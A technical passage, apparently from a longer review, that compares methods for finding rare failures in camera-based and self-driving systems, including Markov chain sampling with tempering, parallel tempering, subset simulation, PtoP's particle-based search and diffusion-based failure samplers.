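If every region stays reachable and the program applies the acceptance test, the samples approach the target distribution wherever the chain starts. For the bus, that distribution puts about 92% of its weight on the failing views and nearly all the rest within a few degrees of them, so a chain that runs long enough will spend almost all its time at or near those views.

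But a chain that starts at 0° first has to get past views where the margin peaks at 0.76. The weight there is smaller than at the 30° dip by a factor of e^(50 × 0.26), or about 440,000, so the chain spends about one step within a degree of the peak for every 440,000 within a degree of the dip. Crossing would typically take hundreds of thousands of steps or more, while a 5° grid needs only 72 renders.

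A wide region of correct answers slows the chain even if it is flat. With no slope to follow, the chain moves at random, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the distance. Crossing 130° in steps of about 10° takes around 170 steps. With several parameters, the chain can also pass a small failure region without entering it.

Dawson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of parameters. It rests on a result in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018), whose full bound for MALA also contains the factor

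e^(40·L·R²)

where R is the radius of the region in which the landscape may have several valleys, and L limits how quickly its slope can change. If L·R² is 0.1, the factor is 55. Doubling the radius raises it to about 9 million. This is an upper limit, so a real chain may be much faster, but it gives no assurance that the chain will cross a wide region quickly.

The proof in *RADIUM* also requires the prior to curve more strongly than the cost. If the prior is a normal distribution, the failure distribution then has a single peak, so the bound doesn't cover the case that matters here, in which a region of correct answers separates two peaks.

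The title of the paper by Ma and colleagues can also mislead. They construct landscapes in which the lowest point lies in one of a huge number of tiny pockets, so the number of steps any optimiser needs to find it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A sampler can finish sooner because that pocket has so little probability that missing it hardly affects the sample. If the sampler must also find the lowest point, its number of steps grows exponentially too. A narrow, rare failure is therefore hard to find with either method.

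### Tempering and parallel chains

Tempering makes the hills easier to cross by multiplying the exponent in the failure distribution by a number τ that rises from 0 towards 1. At τ = 0, the chain samples from the prior and can move among all scenes. At τ = 0.2, the top of the hill in the bus example has 1/13 of the weight of the dip, compared with 1/440,000 without tempering. The chain can therefore cross the hill easily and is likely to be near the failure when τ rises.

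With its usual setting, RADIUM raises τ quickly, passing 0.2 after less than 5% of the rounds and 0.5 after about 14%. Any hill that a chain hasn't crossed by then becomes increasingly hard to cross. Even so, Dawson and Fan found that none of the problems in their earlier paper needed tempering. Their landscapes may have had no high hills, or the random starts may have been enough.

If ten chains start at random angles, at least one will probably begin in the failure's basin. But most will begin outside it and may stay in the harmless dip for the whole run. The share of chains that reach the failure then reflects the size of its basin, not how likely the failure is.

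Parallel tempering lets chains at different values of τ exchange scenes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for accepting an exchange, which in the notation used here is

min(1, e^((τᵢ − τⱼ)·(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)))

where E is how far each chain's scene falls short of failure. Suppose a chain with τ = 1 is in the dip, where E is 25, and a chain with τ = 0.2 has reached the failure, where E is 0. The exponent is 0.8 × 25 = 20, so the program always accepts, and the first chain moves to the failure without crossing the hill. RADIUM's chains don't exchange scenes in this way.

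Subset simulation divides the problem into stages instead. For example, it could estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 through four increasingly severe stages, each with a probability of about 1 in 10 given the one before. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners already combine this method with Markov chains and name scenes with many parameters as its main limitation.

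### Spreading out first, then following a gradient

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, combine global proposals with gradient steps to test self-driving systems. Their program, PtoP, generates random traffic scenes and picks the one furthest from all those it has already run. It then moves the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians closer to a dangerous arrangement by Stein variational gradient descent. This method treats each road user as a particle xᵢ and moves it in the direction

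(1/N) · Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ)·τ·∇h(xⱼ) + β·∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

Here h is the predicted danger, k is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones, τ sets the strength of the gradient, and β weights the repulsion. The first term moves particles towards higher predicted danger, and the second pushes them apart.

Liang and colleagues say the repulsion helps the search cover several kinds of failure. But the particles are road users in the same scene, so the repulsion mainly stops them from crowding together. The random generator keeps one scene different from the next.

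PtoP also takes its gradient from a small network instead of the renderer. The network predicts danger from each road user's position and direction relative to the car, and PtoP retrains it after every run. Near misses count as partly dangerous, so the gradient can guide the search even when nothing collides. Danger that arises only from a misread camera image would be hard for this network to predict, since it never receives the image.

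Liang and colleagues compared PtoP with three other methods in the CARLA driving simulator, repeating each 400-run experiment four times. One of these methods, KING, used gradients to steer the other road users but started from random scenes. Compared with the three methods, PtoP raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68% and the variety of scenes by 9.6%. Violations include crossing a solid line and standing still for more than 15 seconds, so the rate isn't a crash rate.

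The comparison with KING suggests that better starting scenes help a gradient search, but it doesn't show whether PtoP needed a gradient to choose them. Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the spread-out generator with a purely random one, and separately replaced both the generator and the gradient refinement with a genetic algorithm. Neither experiment tests the same spread-out scenes with a gradient-free refinement.

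The choice of simulator is still an obstacle for systems that use a camera. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own simulator, which produces fairly simple images, because CARLA provides no gradients. *UNDREAM* (2025) describes the same choice between realistic simulators without gradients and differentiable renderers that support few moving scenes or weather effects. It offers software to connect the two.

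Other recent methods refine their proposals without a gradient from the renderer. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026) does this for the related problem of recovering scene parameters from a picture. A diffusion model turns random noise into several scenes that could have produced the picture, and an evolutionary search then improves them.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous disturbances found so far, draws new ones from it and repeats. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this method to commercial driving software without changing the planner. Like the random starts of a gradient search, such a sampler can miss whole regions. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based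 Failure Samplers* (2025), a car met traffic from different arms of a crossroads. Crashes with vehicles from the north were much more common, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures involving those from other directions.
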